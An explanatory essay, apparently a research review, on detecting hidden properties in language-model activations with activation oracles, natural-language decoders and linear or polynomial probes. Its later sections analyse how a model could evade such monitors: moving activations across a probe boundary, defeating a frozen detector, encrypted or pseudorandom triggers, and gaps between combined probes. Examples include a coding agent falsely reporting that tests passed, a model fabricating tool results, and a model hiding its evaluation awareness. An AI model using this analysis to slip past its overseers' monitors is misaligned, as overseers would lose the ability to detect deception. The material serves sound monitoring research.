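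Asking the oracles to write their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. It worked better to measure confidence from the probabilities the oracles gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", so the oracles had some information about their own uncertainty that was missing from the numbers they wrote.

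The best method was forced choice, which scores each of the 20 candidate words and picks the highest. It also raised the oracles' accuracy at naming the right word from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%.

Suppose the hidden word is "moon", and an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, "password" 20%, "moon" 15% and "gold" 5%. In free text, the oracle writes "secret". If it is forced to choose between "moon" and "gold", it picks "moon", which has 75% of the remaining probability. In the study, almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and forced choice found the right word in a third to half of those cases.

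A monitor looking for a named property can use this method, because a yes-or-no question is a forced choice between two words, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates. For free text, the most reliable measure was agreement among twenty sampled answers, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* also used as a filter. At the default sampling setting, the agreement rate differed from actual accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Tuning the setting on only five secret words with known answers reduced this error.

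The choice of layer could also determine whether an oracle worked at all. In the study's tests, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from the middle of the target model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. The Gemma-2-9B oracle did best with activations from a quarter of the way through. An auditor who used the same depth for every model could read from a bad layer and wrongly conclude that the activations do not contain the secret.

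### Linear probes on the same tasks

A linear probe has the advantage of training on the exact property it will detect. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gave oracles the same advantage by training them narrowly on a published set of difficult tasks about chains of thought. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. At least on these tasks, using a whole language model instead of a weighted sum of the activations has so far not improved accuracy when labels are available, though more training data might change that.

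In an early experiment with the method behind NLAs, linear probes beat the decoder on all six tasks. Its author trained the decoder on Qwen3-8B, then had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the decoder's descriptions, while the probes answered the same questions directly from the activations. At the final token, the probes scored 88.5% and the decoder 72.5% on whether a text was positive, and the probes scored 94.2% and the decoder 91.5% on whether it was about sport. On identifying the language, the probe scored 99.5%, while the decoder was near chance until its training included multilingual text, which raised its score to 78.5%.

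The decoder was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it wrote its description without knowing the question, and because it was a small early model that could write only 128 tokens. But a test on arithmetic shows that the description lost information the activation contained. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit every time, while the decoder's descriptions included it 52% of the time.

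*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides the most direct comparison on a safety property. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The sign gives each conversation a label that earlier studies lacked. All the detectors came from the original model, so they had no information about what the sign meant, and they used activations from before it appeared.

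The table shows the AUROC of the best linear probe, the best activation oracle and the best version of the Jacobian Lens at the token just before the model starts reasoning. The Jacobian Lens turns an activation into scores for words by replacing the model's later layers with their average effect. The researchers used it to compare the scores for words about evaluation with the scores for words about deployment.

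| Benchmark | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the three is reliable, and the numbers are probably too high, because the researchers tried ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 versions of the oracle and reported the best. An untrained copy of the model, given the same choice of 18 versions, had a median of 0.580, so training the oracle added only about 0.05.

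The ranking also depends on whether BBH is included. In BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a detector can score well there without measuring awareness. Without BBH, the medians are 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle, so the oracle is slightly ahead of the probe. The study is stronger evidence that these detectors are weak than that any one of them is best.

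A probe also needs labels that suit the case. Several of the study's probes were trained on prompts that told the model whether it was in a test, and they did worse than chance on WildChat. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model had remarked on being tested. A probe trained on poor labels may reveal little even when the activations contain the answer.

### Text inversion

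An oracle can correctly answer a question about a conversation without detecting anything beyond the words in it. It can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any language model could. This is called text inversion, and the original training encourages it, since in most of the examples the oracle has to produce neighbouring tokens.

An oracle that only reconstructs the model's text from its activations adds nothing to reading the transcript. Suppose a model writes "I will tell the user the tests passed" after the tests have failed. An oracle might rebuild most of that sentence and report deception, but a monitor with the transcript has the exact sentence and can reach the same verdict with less compute. If a deceptive model writes nothing suspicious, the rebuilt text contains nothing suspicious either, so the oracle would miss the hidden deception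 that activations are read to detect.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that some popular tests can't distinguish a decoder that reads activations from a model that works from the text alone. The questions included which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, a trained decoder given the activations and an ordinary model given only the text both averaged 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better, at 0.68 against 0.61.

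Li and colleagues then carried out the inversion explicitly. They trained one model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations and gave its reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the question. This two-step method beat the decoder on four of the six kinds of question, though sometimes by only a point, and lost on two about athletes. The result shows that inversion would be enough to explain most of the decoder's score, though it doesn't prove that the decoder works that way.

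When the decoder had learned facts that the target model lacked, it often presented them as if they had come from the activations. Oracles usually start as copies of the target model, so a correct answer about a well-known fact may come from the oracle's own training rather than from the activations.

Training similarly rewards NLAs for repeating the source text, because this helps the second model rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions contained runs of copied text averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full NLA. Copying could therefore account for much of the reward, although it did not seem to harm the NLA's results on most of their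 tests.

Researchers can control for inversion in several ways. Secret-word tests use a word that never appears in the text, so rebuilding the text can only produce a wrong answer. AObench includes a test that takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. In an earlier test of this kind, 54 short passages appeared both after complete problems and after problems missing a necessary fact, and the original oracle gave the same verdict in both contexts for 53 of them. The target model may not have detected that the fact was missing, in which case the activations contained no difference to find. The newer oracles improved significantly on the AObench version.

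Another control is to measure what a decoder adds for someone who already has the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this with odd behaviour found in real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. Renaming the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Agents had to predict from the transcript whether such an edit would change the model's behaviour, and some could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

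None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model, and this held for predictors from all three companies. The tools changed the agents' answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect. This finding is about causes, which may be harder to recover than whether a property is present. Still, it suggests that a decoder can produce plausible descriptions without helping someone who can already read the text.

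Bazzani and Mossing found a case where NLA descriptions did help. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it received NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it received the text. The activations evidently held information that Qwen could not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A decoder therefore adds most when no stronger model can work out the answer from the transcript.

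### Questions without labelled examples

All the comparisons with probes assume that somebody has chosen a property and collected examples of it. That is feasible for a question like "Is this answer sycophantic?", but "Why is the model about to change its mind?" has no fixed list of answers, so there is nothing to label and no single direction for a linear probe to learn. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found no advantage over probes on narrow tasks and recommends oracles for open questions like this one. It also predicts that oracles will be useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

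The oracle in *Activation Oracles* was also more convenient than the rival methods. On the secret-keeping models, it needed one plain question, chosen from two wordings, while the other methods needed pipelines of up to four steps, optimised by hand for each task. A probe could probably have done better on the secret words if its designer had known the candidates, since probes in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguished secret-word models with over 98% accuracy. But an auditor who knew which words to train on would already have narrowed the search a great deal.

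Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test is closer to what a safety auditor might face. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a required tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions of those passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", although nobody had asked about fabrication. A judge that read the descriptions for signs of fabrication wrongly flagged about 1% of those from honest transcripts. An auditor who found such a phrase could then collect honest and fabricated records and train a linear probe to check every later transcript, using a fraction of the compute the NLA needs.

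## Does a more powerful decoder leave less room for evasion?

Language decoders showed little advantage over linear probes on the properties tested so far, but none of the target models in those tests had learned to rearrange its activations. A linear probe depends on the property appearing as a difference along one direction. If training pushed a model to store the property in another form, a language decoder might still find it because it has far more capacity, which is the range of patterns a detector can express.

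### Four points that no line can separate

Suppose two entries of an activation encode facts about a coding agent's test run. The first is 1 if the tests failed and −1 if they passed. The second is 1 if the agent reports a pass and −1 if it reports a failure. A detector should flag (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the report is false. The report is true at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

No linear probe can classify all four reports correctly. The two false reports average to (0, 0), and so do the two true ones, so each pair's scores average to the probe's constant *b*. If both false reports scored above the threshold and both true ones below it, *b* would have to be above and below the threshold at once.

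A linear probe can still get three of the four right. With *w* = (1, 1), *b* = 0 and a threshold of 1, the false reports score 2 and −2 and the true ones both score 0, so the probe catches half of the false reports without a false alarm. But ordinary training would not find this probe. Logistic regression minimises the average log loss, which is lowest here when both weights are zero and every activation gets a probability of 50%. The AUROC is 0.5 for any weights, so judging by that measure, the activations would also seem to contain nothing useful.

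Multiplying the two entries separates the false reports from the true ones, because the product is 1 for both false reports and −1 for both true ones. A nonlinear probe can also separate them with ReLU units by computing |*h*₁ + *h*₂| − |*h*₁ − *h*₂|, which is 2 for the false reports and −2 for the true ones. Each absolute value takes two units, since |*a*| = ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(−*a*), so four units are enough for a perfect probe, whereas the fitted linear probe is useless.

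### What linear erasure leaves behind

Belrose and colleagues proved the general rule behind this example in *LEACE* (2023). If positive and negative cases have the same average activation, no linear score can achieve a lower average loss than a constant under any convex loss function, including the log loss used in logistic regression. Conversely, if no linear score beats a constant on any convex loss, the two averages must be equal.

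The first half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Because the score is linear, the average score is also the score of the average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, they therefore have the same average score, and a constant could do just as well as the probe. For the converse, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to a constant probe lowers its log loss, so the constant was not the best choice.

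The same paper turns the rule into a method for erasing a concept from activations:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives both classes the same average. Of all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, this one equalizes the averages with the smallest mean squared change.

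Suppose the coding agent's activation had a third entry, equal to 1 when the report is false and −1 when it is true. A linear probe could use that entry alone. LEACE would set it to zero and leave the other two unchanged, because only the third entry correlates with the label. This leaves the original four-point example, where a fitted linear probe does no better than guessing but a curved one classifies every point correctly.

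A linear score can still be useful when both classes have the same average. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that AUROC measures how a score ranks cases, not its average loss. Suppose each activation is a single number, with three positive cases at 1, 1 and −2 and every negative case at 0. Both classes average zero, so a fitted logistic probe gives a constant score and an AUROC of 0.5. Using the activation itself as the score would rank two of the three positives above every negative, for an AUROC of 0.67. A fitted probe at chance therefore doesn't prove that every linear probe would fail.

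Xu and colleagues offered a way to measure what different detectors can extract in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, published in 2020. For a family *V* of detectors and a label *z*, the usable information (or V-information) is:

*I*_V(*h* → *z*) = *H*_V(*z*) − *H*_V(*z* | *h*)

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any detector in the family can reach without the activation, and the second is the lowest with it. When two labels are equally common, the lowest loss without the activation is 1 bit. In the four-point example, linear probes still have a loss of 1 bit with the activation, so the usable information is zero. A family that includes the product of the two entries can reach zero loss, so the usable information is 1 bit.

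The most precise form of the argument for capacity is that adding detectors to a family can never reduce the usable information. Computation can also increase usable information. If a later layer of the target model multiplies the two entries and stores the result, linear probes on that layer get the full bit, even though the layer adds no information that the earlier activation lacked. A language decoder could do this multiplication itself, but the developer might get the same benefit by moving a linear probe to a later layer.

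How much a model's performance suffers when it stores a concept only in a nonlinear form depends on how much the model relies on the linear form. *LEACE* reports that erasing linear information about gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an early language model, reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing parts of speech hurt performance much more. When the researchers removed all linear information about them from the input to every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its loss on predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

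A model that stopped representing such a concept linearly might therefore perform worse, which would limit this kind of evasion. But the experiment kept the model's weights fixed, and a model in training could adapt its later layers to a nonlinear representation. The paper leaves open whether training could get around a linear constraint by encoding a concept in a completely nonlinear way.

### The distance to a changed verdict

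Evasion also depends on how far an activation has to move before the detector's verdict changes, and greater capacity doesn't necessarily increase that distance. For a linear probe, the distance has an exact formula. Let the score be *w*·*h* + *b*, with the threshold at zero, and let *δ* be the change in the activation. To reach the boundary, the change must satisfy:

*w*·*δ* = −(*w*·*h* + *b*)

The size of a dot product is never more than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so |*w*·*h* + *b*| ≤ ‖*w*‖ ‖*δ*‖. Dividing by ‖*w*‖ gives:

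‖*δ*‖ ≥ |*w*·*h* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

The shortest change runs parallel to *w* and has exactly this length.

A nonlinear detector *f* needs a limit on how quickly its score can change. It has a Lipschitz constant *L* if moving an activation by a distance *r* never changes the score by more than *L* times *r*. Bringing a score of *f*(*h*) to zero then takes a change of at least:

‖*δ*‖ ≥ |*f*(*h*)| / *L*

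The formula gives the exact distance for a linear probe, where *L* is ‖*w*‖, but only a lower bound for a curved detector. Multiplying all of a detector's scores by ten makes it look more confident but also multiplies *L* by ten, so the bound stays the same.

In the four-point example, the best line has the score *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1. At (1, 1) this score is 1 and ‖*w*‖ is √2, so the distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The product *h*₁*h*₂ is also 1 there. Inside the circle through the four points, the product never changes faster than √2 per unit of distance, so the lower bound on the distance to its boundary is also about 0.71. The actual distance is 1, because the product reaches zero only when one of the entries does. In this example, the curved detector is both more robust and more accurate than the line.

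Another curved detector also classifies all four points correctly but is much easier to evade. It flags an activation only if it lies within 0.1 of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so moving a false report's activation by slightly more than 0.1 avoids detection. Training determines whether a high-capacity detector is robust or fragile, and training on few examples could produce tight boundaries like these.

The data also limit how robust any detector can be. If a positive and a negative activation are a distance *D* apart, a detector that classifies both correctly must have its boundary within *D*/2 of at least one of them. In the example, the closest points with opposite labels are 2 apart, and the product detector achieves the maximum possible worst-case distance of 1. If a linear probe already has its boundary halfway between the closest points with opposite labels, a language decoder of any size can't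 improve on that worst-case distance.

For language decoders, the Lipschitz bound is almost useless. Suppose each of a decoder's 30 layers can stretch the difference between two activations by at most a factor of 1.5. Together they could stretch it by a factor of up to 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000. If the "Yes" score exceeds the "No" score by 5, the bound guarantees only that a change shorter than about 0.00003 can't reverse the answer. The smallest change that does reverse it could be far larger, so the bound isn't evidence that decoders are fragile. To test for fragility, a developer would have to search for that change and compare its size with the same measurement for a probe on the same activations.

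A short distance doesn't guarantee that evasion is possible either, because the target model has to keep showing the property. Moving (1, 1) to (0, 1) brings the product to zero, but it also deletes the agent's record of whether the tests failed. If later layers need that record to produce the false report, the change would prevent the report as well as its detection.

### Getting past one detector without removing the information

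A target model can evade a particular detector while keeping all the information in its activations. Suppose the coding agent reverses the sign of its first entry, so that failed tests become −1 and passed tests become 1. The false reports are now at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The original product detector gets all four cases wrong, but refitting it with the opposite sign corrects them all. The usable information is still 1 bit, because it depends on the best detector in the family. A frozen detector is only one member of that family, so it can fail even when another member would work.

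In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg found that a representation trained to defeat one decoder can still be read by another. They trained a text classifier together with an adversary, a second network that predicted demographic facts about the text's author from the classifier's internal representation. They rewarded the classifier for making these predictions fail, and the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. When they then trained a new network on the finished representations, it recovered the demographic facts with accuracy substantially above chance.

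The adversary in that study was refitted throughout the classifier's training, but it still missed information that a newly trained network could find. A developer who monitors a model during training should therefore sometimes train a new detector as well as updating the old one. If the new detector finds the property after the old one has stopped finding it, the model has evaded the old detector. If neither finds it, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that neither can use.

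Linear probes can miss information that other linear probes would find. An older erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left. *LEACE* reports that after 20 rounds on BERT's activations, linear classifiers could still identify parts of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Those rounds removed 360 dimensions, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. Deleting the directions that one probe uses may therefore have little effect on the next probe.

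Even LEACE leaves linear information within subgroups. When the coding agent's tests failed, the second entry alone separates true from false reports. It also separates them when the tests passed, but with the sign reversed. A developer could solve the four-point example without a curved detector by fitting one linear probe to each group.

He and colleagues show that this kind of leakage is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 80% of deceptive transcripts and 20% of honest ones involve coding, and a linear score for "this is a coding task" averages 1 on coding tasks and 0 on others. The deceptive transcripts then average 0.8 and the honest ones 0.2, so the score carries some information about deception. If the gap between coding and other tasks is the same in both groups, the two averages can match only if deceptive transcripts score 0.6 lower than honest ones on the same kind of task. A probe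 fitted only to coding tasks could then use that difference to detect deception.

If deception is more common in some kinds of task than others, and the activations linearly encode the kind of task, then the average activations for deceptive and honest examples can't be equal both overall and within every kind. A model could therefore learn during training to evade a probe fitted to all the data and still be detectable by probes fitted to each kind of task. A developer could use separate probes to make evasion harder while keeping the detectors linear, but this requires labelled examples of each kind.

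He et al. tested the idea on vision models. After they applied LEACE to 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about the erased attribute remained within subgroups for all four models. They also erased the presence of a chest tube from activations on chest X-rays. The tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung, which appeared in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube. An attempt to recover the tube's presence from the erased data as a whole did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The results show that a detector can perform badly on a whole dataset while the property remains readable within parts of it. They don't show what a language model would do under training, because He et al. used a formula to edit the activations of fixed vision models.

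### Patterns that a detector can represent but not learn

More capacity also makes the learning problem harder. If the property in the coding example depended on the product of six entries, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, no product of five or fewer entries would correlate with the label. A polynomial detector limited to such products would therefore fit a constant, just as logistic regression did with two entries. Allowing products of six would let the detector represent this property, but not one that depends on the product of seven entries.

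A detector that allows products of six entries can represent the property, but training has to find the right six. An activation with 4,000 entries has about 8 million possible pairs and about 5.7 billion billion possible sets of six. A developer with a few thousand labelled examples could easily find a detector that fits all of them but does no better than chance on new cases.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, gives an extreme case of this problem using a pseudorandom function from cryptography. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute its outputs quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random bits. The paper considers a model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of the function's output for the current input is 1. The set of inputs that trigger misbehaviour then looks random to anyone without the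 key.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient predictor could beat chance on new inputs to the pseudorandom function. A tester could then use it to tell that function from a truly random one. The tester trains the predictor on some outputs from an unknown source, which is one of the two functions, and has it predict others. If the source is truly random, the new outputs are independent coin flips and the predictor is right half the time. If the predictor does noticeably better, the source is the pseudorandom function. But no efficient algorithm can tell the two functions apart, so no such predictor exists.

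Haralambiev concludes that nonlinear probes can't solve the problem in general. A large enough network can represent a pseudorandom function, but it can't learn one from a practical number of examples, so it memorises its training set and does no better than chance on everything else. The argument is sound for predicting the trigger from inputs, and it also applies to a language model that reads only the text, however capable the model is.

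The argument is much weaker when it moves from inputs to activations. Haralambiev treats the target model and the probe together as one efficient algorithm that predicts the trigger from the input. But calculating the activations requires the target model's weights, which contain the key, and an algorithm with the key can predict the trigger without breaking any cryptographic assumption. For example, if the model calculates the trigger bit and stores it in one entry of an activation, a linear probe with a single nonzero weight could read the bit perfectly, and the function would still be just as secure against anyone without the key.

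The proof covers activations from layers before the key has had any effect, since these contain nothing about the trigger beyond the input itself. It doesn't cover later layers, where the model has to use the trigger to change its behaviour. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the model as a black box, and only conjectures that the result extends to detectors that can inspect the model's internals. Proving this would require a form of program obfuscation that hides the calculation at every intermediate step.

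*LEACE* raises a related worst case, in which a model encrypts the concept within its activations. No efficient detector could decrypt it without the key, but the target model's own later layers would need to decrypt it to use it. An activation oracle that starts as a copy of the target model would also have those layers, so it might recover the concept where a small probe couldn't. An equally large decoder built from another model would not have this possible advantage. The oracle would also lose it if the target learned the encryption in later fine-tuning, because the oracle's copy of the weights would be out of date.

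There is little evidence that ordinary training produces triggers of this kind. Haralambiev argues that training a model to justify harmful behaviour pushes it towards more complex triggers, but lists their actual complexity as an open question. In the accompanying experiment, two models learned to be hostile when users asked about losing weight. That trigger is simple enough for an ordinary text classifier to learn, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

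The experiment didn't test nonlinear probes either. Its linear probes for deception almost always caught the model that gave no justification but often missed the one that justified its hostility. In the middle layers that the paper emphasises, they flagged the justifying model 21% of the time and the harmless original model 33% of the time. With so many false positives at that threshold, the result can't show much about detection.

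The justifying model may not have represented its behaviour as deception at all, in which case the miss was not evasion. When Haralambiev converted the final layer's activations into scores for words, words related to hate had a positive average score in the justifying model and a negative one in the other. A probe for hostility might therefore have done better, and changing the property to detect might have helped more than using a detector with more capacity.

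### What curved probes gained in practice

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, measured how much extra capacity helps on a real monitoring task, classifying prompts as harmful or harmless. Their detector starts with a linear probe and adds polynomial terms:

score = *b* + *w*·*h* + Σ*ₖ* Σ*ᵣ* *λₖᵣ*(*uₖᵣ*·*h*)*ᵏ*

Here *k* runs from 2 to 5, and *h* is the average activation over the prompt's tokens. Each added term takes the dot product of *h* with a learned vector *u*, raises it to the power *k* and multiplies it by a learned weight *λ*. In the four-point example, two second-order terms would be enough. With vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and weights ¼ and −¼, they sum to exactly *h*₁*h*₂.

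Training adds the terms one order at a time and freezes the earlier ones. The finished detector therefore contains the original linear probe, and a developer can stop after any order to save compute. The researchers used 64 learned vectors for each order because giving every possible product its own weight would have required far too many parameters.

The detectors were trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes many prompts written to get around safety measures. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the test prompts came from the dataset's separate test set. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

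| Target model | Linear, validation | Fifth-order, validation | Linear, test | Fifth-order, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The fifth-order detector did better than the linear probe on every model, but its largest gain on the test set was 1.35 points. On Qwen, its gain fell from 1.85 points on validation data to 0.04 on the test set. A simpler curved probe, which uses only products of two entries, scored 1.33 points higher than the linear probe on Qwen's validation data but 0.66 points lower on the test set. The more complex probes evidently learned some patterns specific to the training data.

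Gains on some kinds of harm were larger than the average. For Gemma, the fifth-order detector was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. These categories may depend more on combinations of features, as false reports do in the coding example, though the study didn't test this explanation. For instance, a person's name and a request for an address may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

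Extra capacity also helped on ToxicChat, a dataset the researchers had not used for training. The linear probe caught 78.7% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless ones. The fifth-order detector caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. Because it did better on both measures, the comparison doesn't depend on setting equal false-positive rates. On a third dataset, from OpenAI, the fifth-order detector caught 90.0% of harmful texts and the linear probe caught 85.4%, but both wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

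These improvements required many more parameters. At the layer used for the closest comparison on Gemma, the linear probe had 5,377 parameters and an F1 score of 86.9, while the fifth-order detector had about 1.38 million and scored 88.5. The scores levelled off when the researchers extended the polynomial to the tenth order. Much larger language models that read the prompts as text did no better than the probes, with GPT-4o mini scoring 86.6 and Claude 3 Haiku 83.2. But those models weren't trained on the dataset's definition of harm, so their lower scores don't rule out a benefit from size.

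Oldfield and colleagues measured accuracy, not resistance to evasion. Some of the prompts were designed to get around safety measures, but neither the prompts nor the target models had been adapted to evade these detectors. If harmful prompts already differ from harmless ones along a single direction, a nonlinear detector can add little. Its advantage over a linear probe could grow if a model learned to remove that linear difference, or disappear if the model also learned to evade the nonlinear detector.

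A developer who runs the polynomial detector in its compute-saving mode could also lose the benefit of its capacity. In that mode, the linear probe scores each prompt first, and the higher-order terms run only if the result is uncertain. This would work well in the four-point example, where a fitted linear probe gives every case a probability of 50%, so the higher-order terms would always run. But if an activation moved far enough to the harmless side of the linear boundary, the detector would clear it without running the higher-order terms.

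## Does reading more concepts, layers and tokens make evasion harder?

A developer can also broaden a detector without making any of its parts more complex. Sixteen linear probes could each look for a different sign of deception, at several layers and on every token. A model that hid one sign might still show another. A language decoder can cover even more concepts, because its user can ask about anything.

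Using more linear probes can partly make up for the limited capacity of each one. In the coding agent's four-point example, the linear probe with weights of (1, 1) caught only one of the two false reports. A second probe with weights of (−1, −1) catches the other, so flagging a report when either probe exceeds its threshold catches both false reports without flagging a true one. But no set of linear probes combined this way can flag an activation midway between two that it doesn't flag, because each probe's score there is the average of two scores below its threshold.

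### The activations that no probe flags

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applied this any-of-K rule to language models and called the result a safety polytope. A probe's half-space is the side of its flat boundary that it doesn't flag. With *K* probes and every threshold at zero, an activation looks innocent only if it lies in all *K* half-spaces:

*S* = {*h* : *wₖ*·*h* + *bₖ* ≤ 0 for every *k* from 1 to *K*}

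Adding a probe never enlarges *S* and may shrink it, but *S* can still be very large. Enclosing an area on a sheet of paper takes at least three straight lines, and enclosing a volume in a room takes at least four planes. If activations have 4,096 entries, enclosing a region of them takes at least 4,097 probes. With only 16 probes, at least 4,080 independent directions are perpendicular to all the weight vectors, and an activation can move any distance along them without changing any probe's score.

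The 16-probe detector in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves a region of this kind, although its nonlinear version defines the half-spaces in the transformed features φ(*h*). The size of *S* alone doesn't determine how easy evasion is, because many of the free directions may be useless to the target model. The distance a deceptive activation has to move to enter *S* also matters.

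Suppose all *K* probes fire with a score of 1, every weight vector has length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is *ρ*, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for identical ones. The shortest change that brings every score to zero runs against the sum of the weight vectors. Moving by −*c* times that sum lowers each score by *c*(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*), so *c* must be 1/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*). The sum has length √(*K*(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)), which gives a distance of:

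‖*δ*‖ = √(*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*))

The distance is 1 for one probe and 4 for sixteen perpendicular probes, but only 1.05 for sixteen probes that point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9 between each pair.

The calculation also assumes that every probe fires, but the 16-probe detector's training requires only one probe to catch each harmful token. If only one fires, evasion requires moving the activation far enough to stop that probe firing without triggering another. Specialised probes therefore cover more kinds of harm, but may not increase the distance the activation must move to evade detection for any particular kind.

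Duplication among probes seems common. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, varied the number of boundaries from 2 to 25 for each of 14 categories of harm. For discrimination and violence, unsafe examples crossed more boundaries as the number grew, but accuracy stayed flat because the extra boundaries mostly repeated existing ones. When they fitted the boundaries to sparse-autoencoder features instead, two were enough for the best accuracy in 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. They didn't test resistance to evasion, but their results suggest that the number of probes can greatly overstate how much a detector covers.

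### The price in false alarms

Each added probe can also raise false alarms. If sixteen probes each flag 1% of innocent cases, independently of one another, the share that sets off at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.149

If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of innocent cases, together they flag about 15%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each probe's own rate *α* has to satisfy 1 − (1 − *α*)¹⁶ = 0.01, so *α* is about 0.06%, or one innocent case in 1,600. A threshold that strict is hard to set because so few benign examples exceed it. The 16-probe study fitted its detector on 750 benign completions, and a probe with that rate would be expected to flag fewer than one of them.

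The stricter threshold also lowers recall. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the deceptive cases centred 3 standard deviations above the innocent ones. A single probe catches about 75% of the deceptive cases at a 1% false-positive rate, but about 41% at 0.06%. So if only one of the sixteen probes responds to some kind of deception, adding the other fifteen nearly halves recall on that kind. Two probes that respond to it independently would catch about 65% between them, and three about 80%. In this example, using sixteen probes gives better recall than using one only if at least three of them detect the same deception independently.

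In practice, probes are rarely independent. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 16 linear probes to Gemma-2-9B, each for a different type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. The probes' scores fell into four groups. In the most closely correlated group, which included the evasion, forgery and white-lie probes, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Only the counterfeit probe was in a group by itself. The researchers trained all 16 probes on the same simple factual statements, which may have made the probes more alike than separate training data would have.

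Correlated probes tend to raise false alarms on the same innocent cases, so combining them produces a lower false alarm rate than the 15% estimate. They also offer less protection, because a change that lowers one score will probably lower the others. A developer can avoid assuming independence by running all the probes on the same innocent transcripts and setting one threshold for the highest score.

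Reading more tokens also increases false alarms if a single high score is enough to trigger the detector, as with the NLA rule that needed only one flagged description out of 50. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so their errors overlap, but a long transcript still creates many chances for a false alarm.

### Reading layers and tokens together

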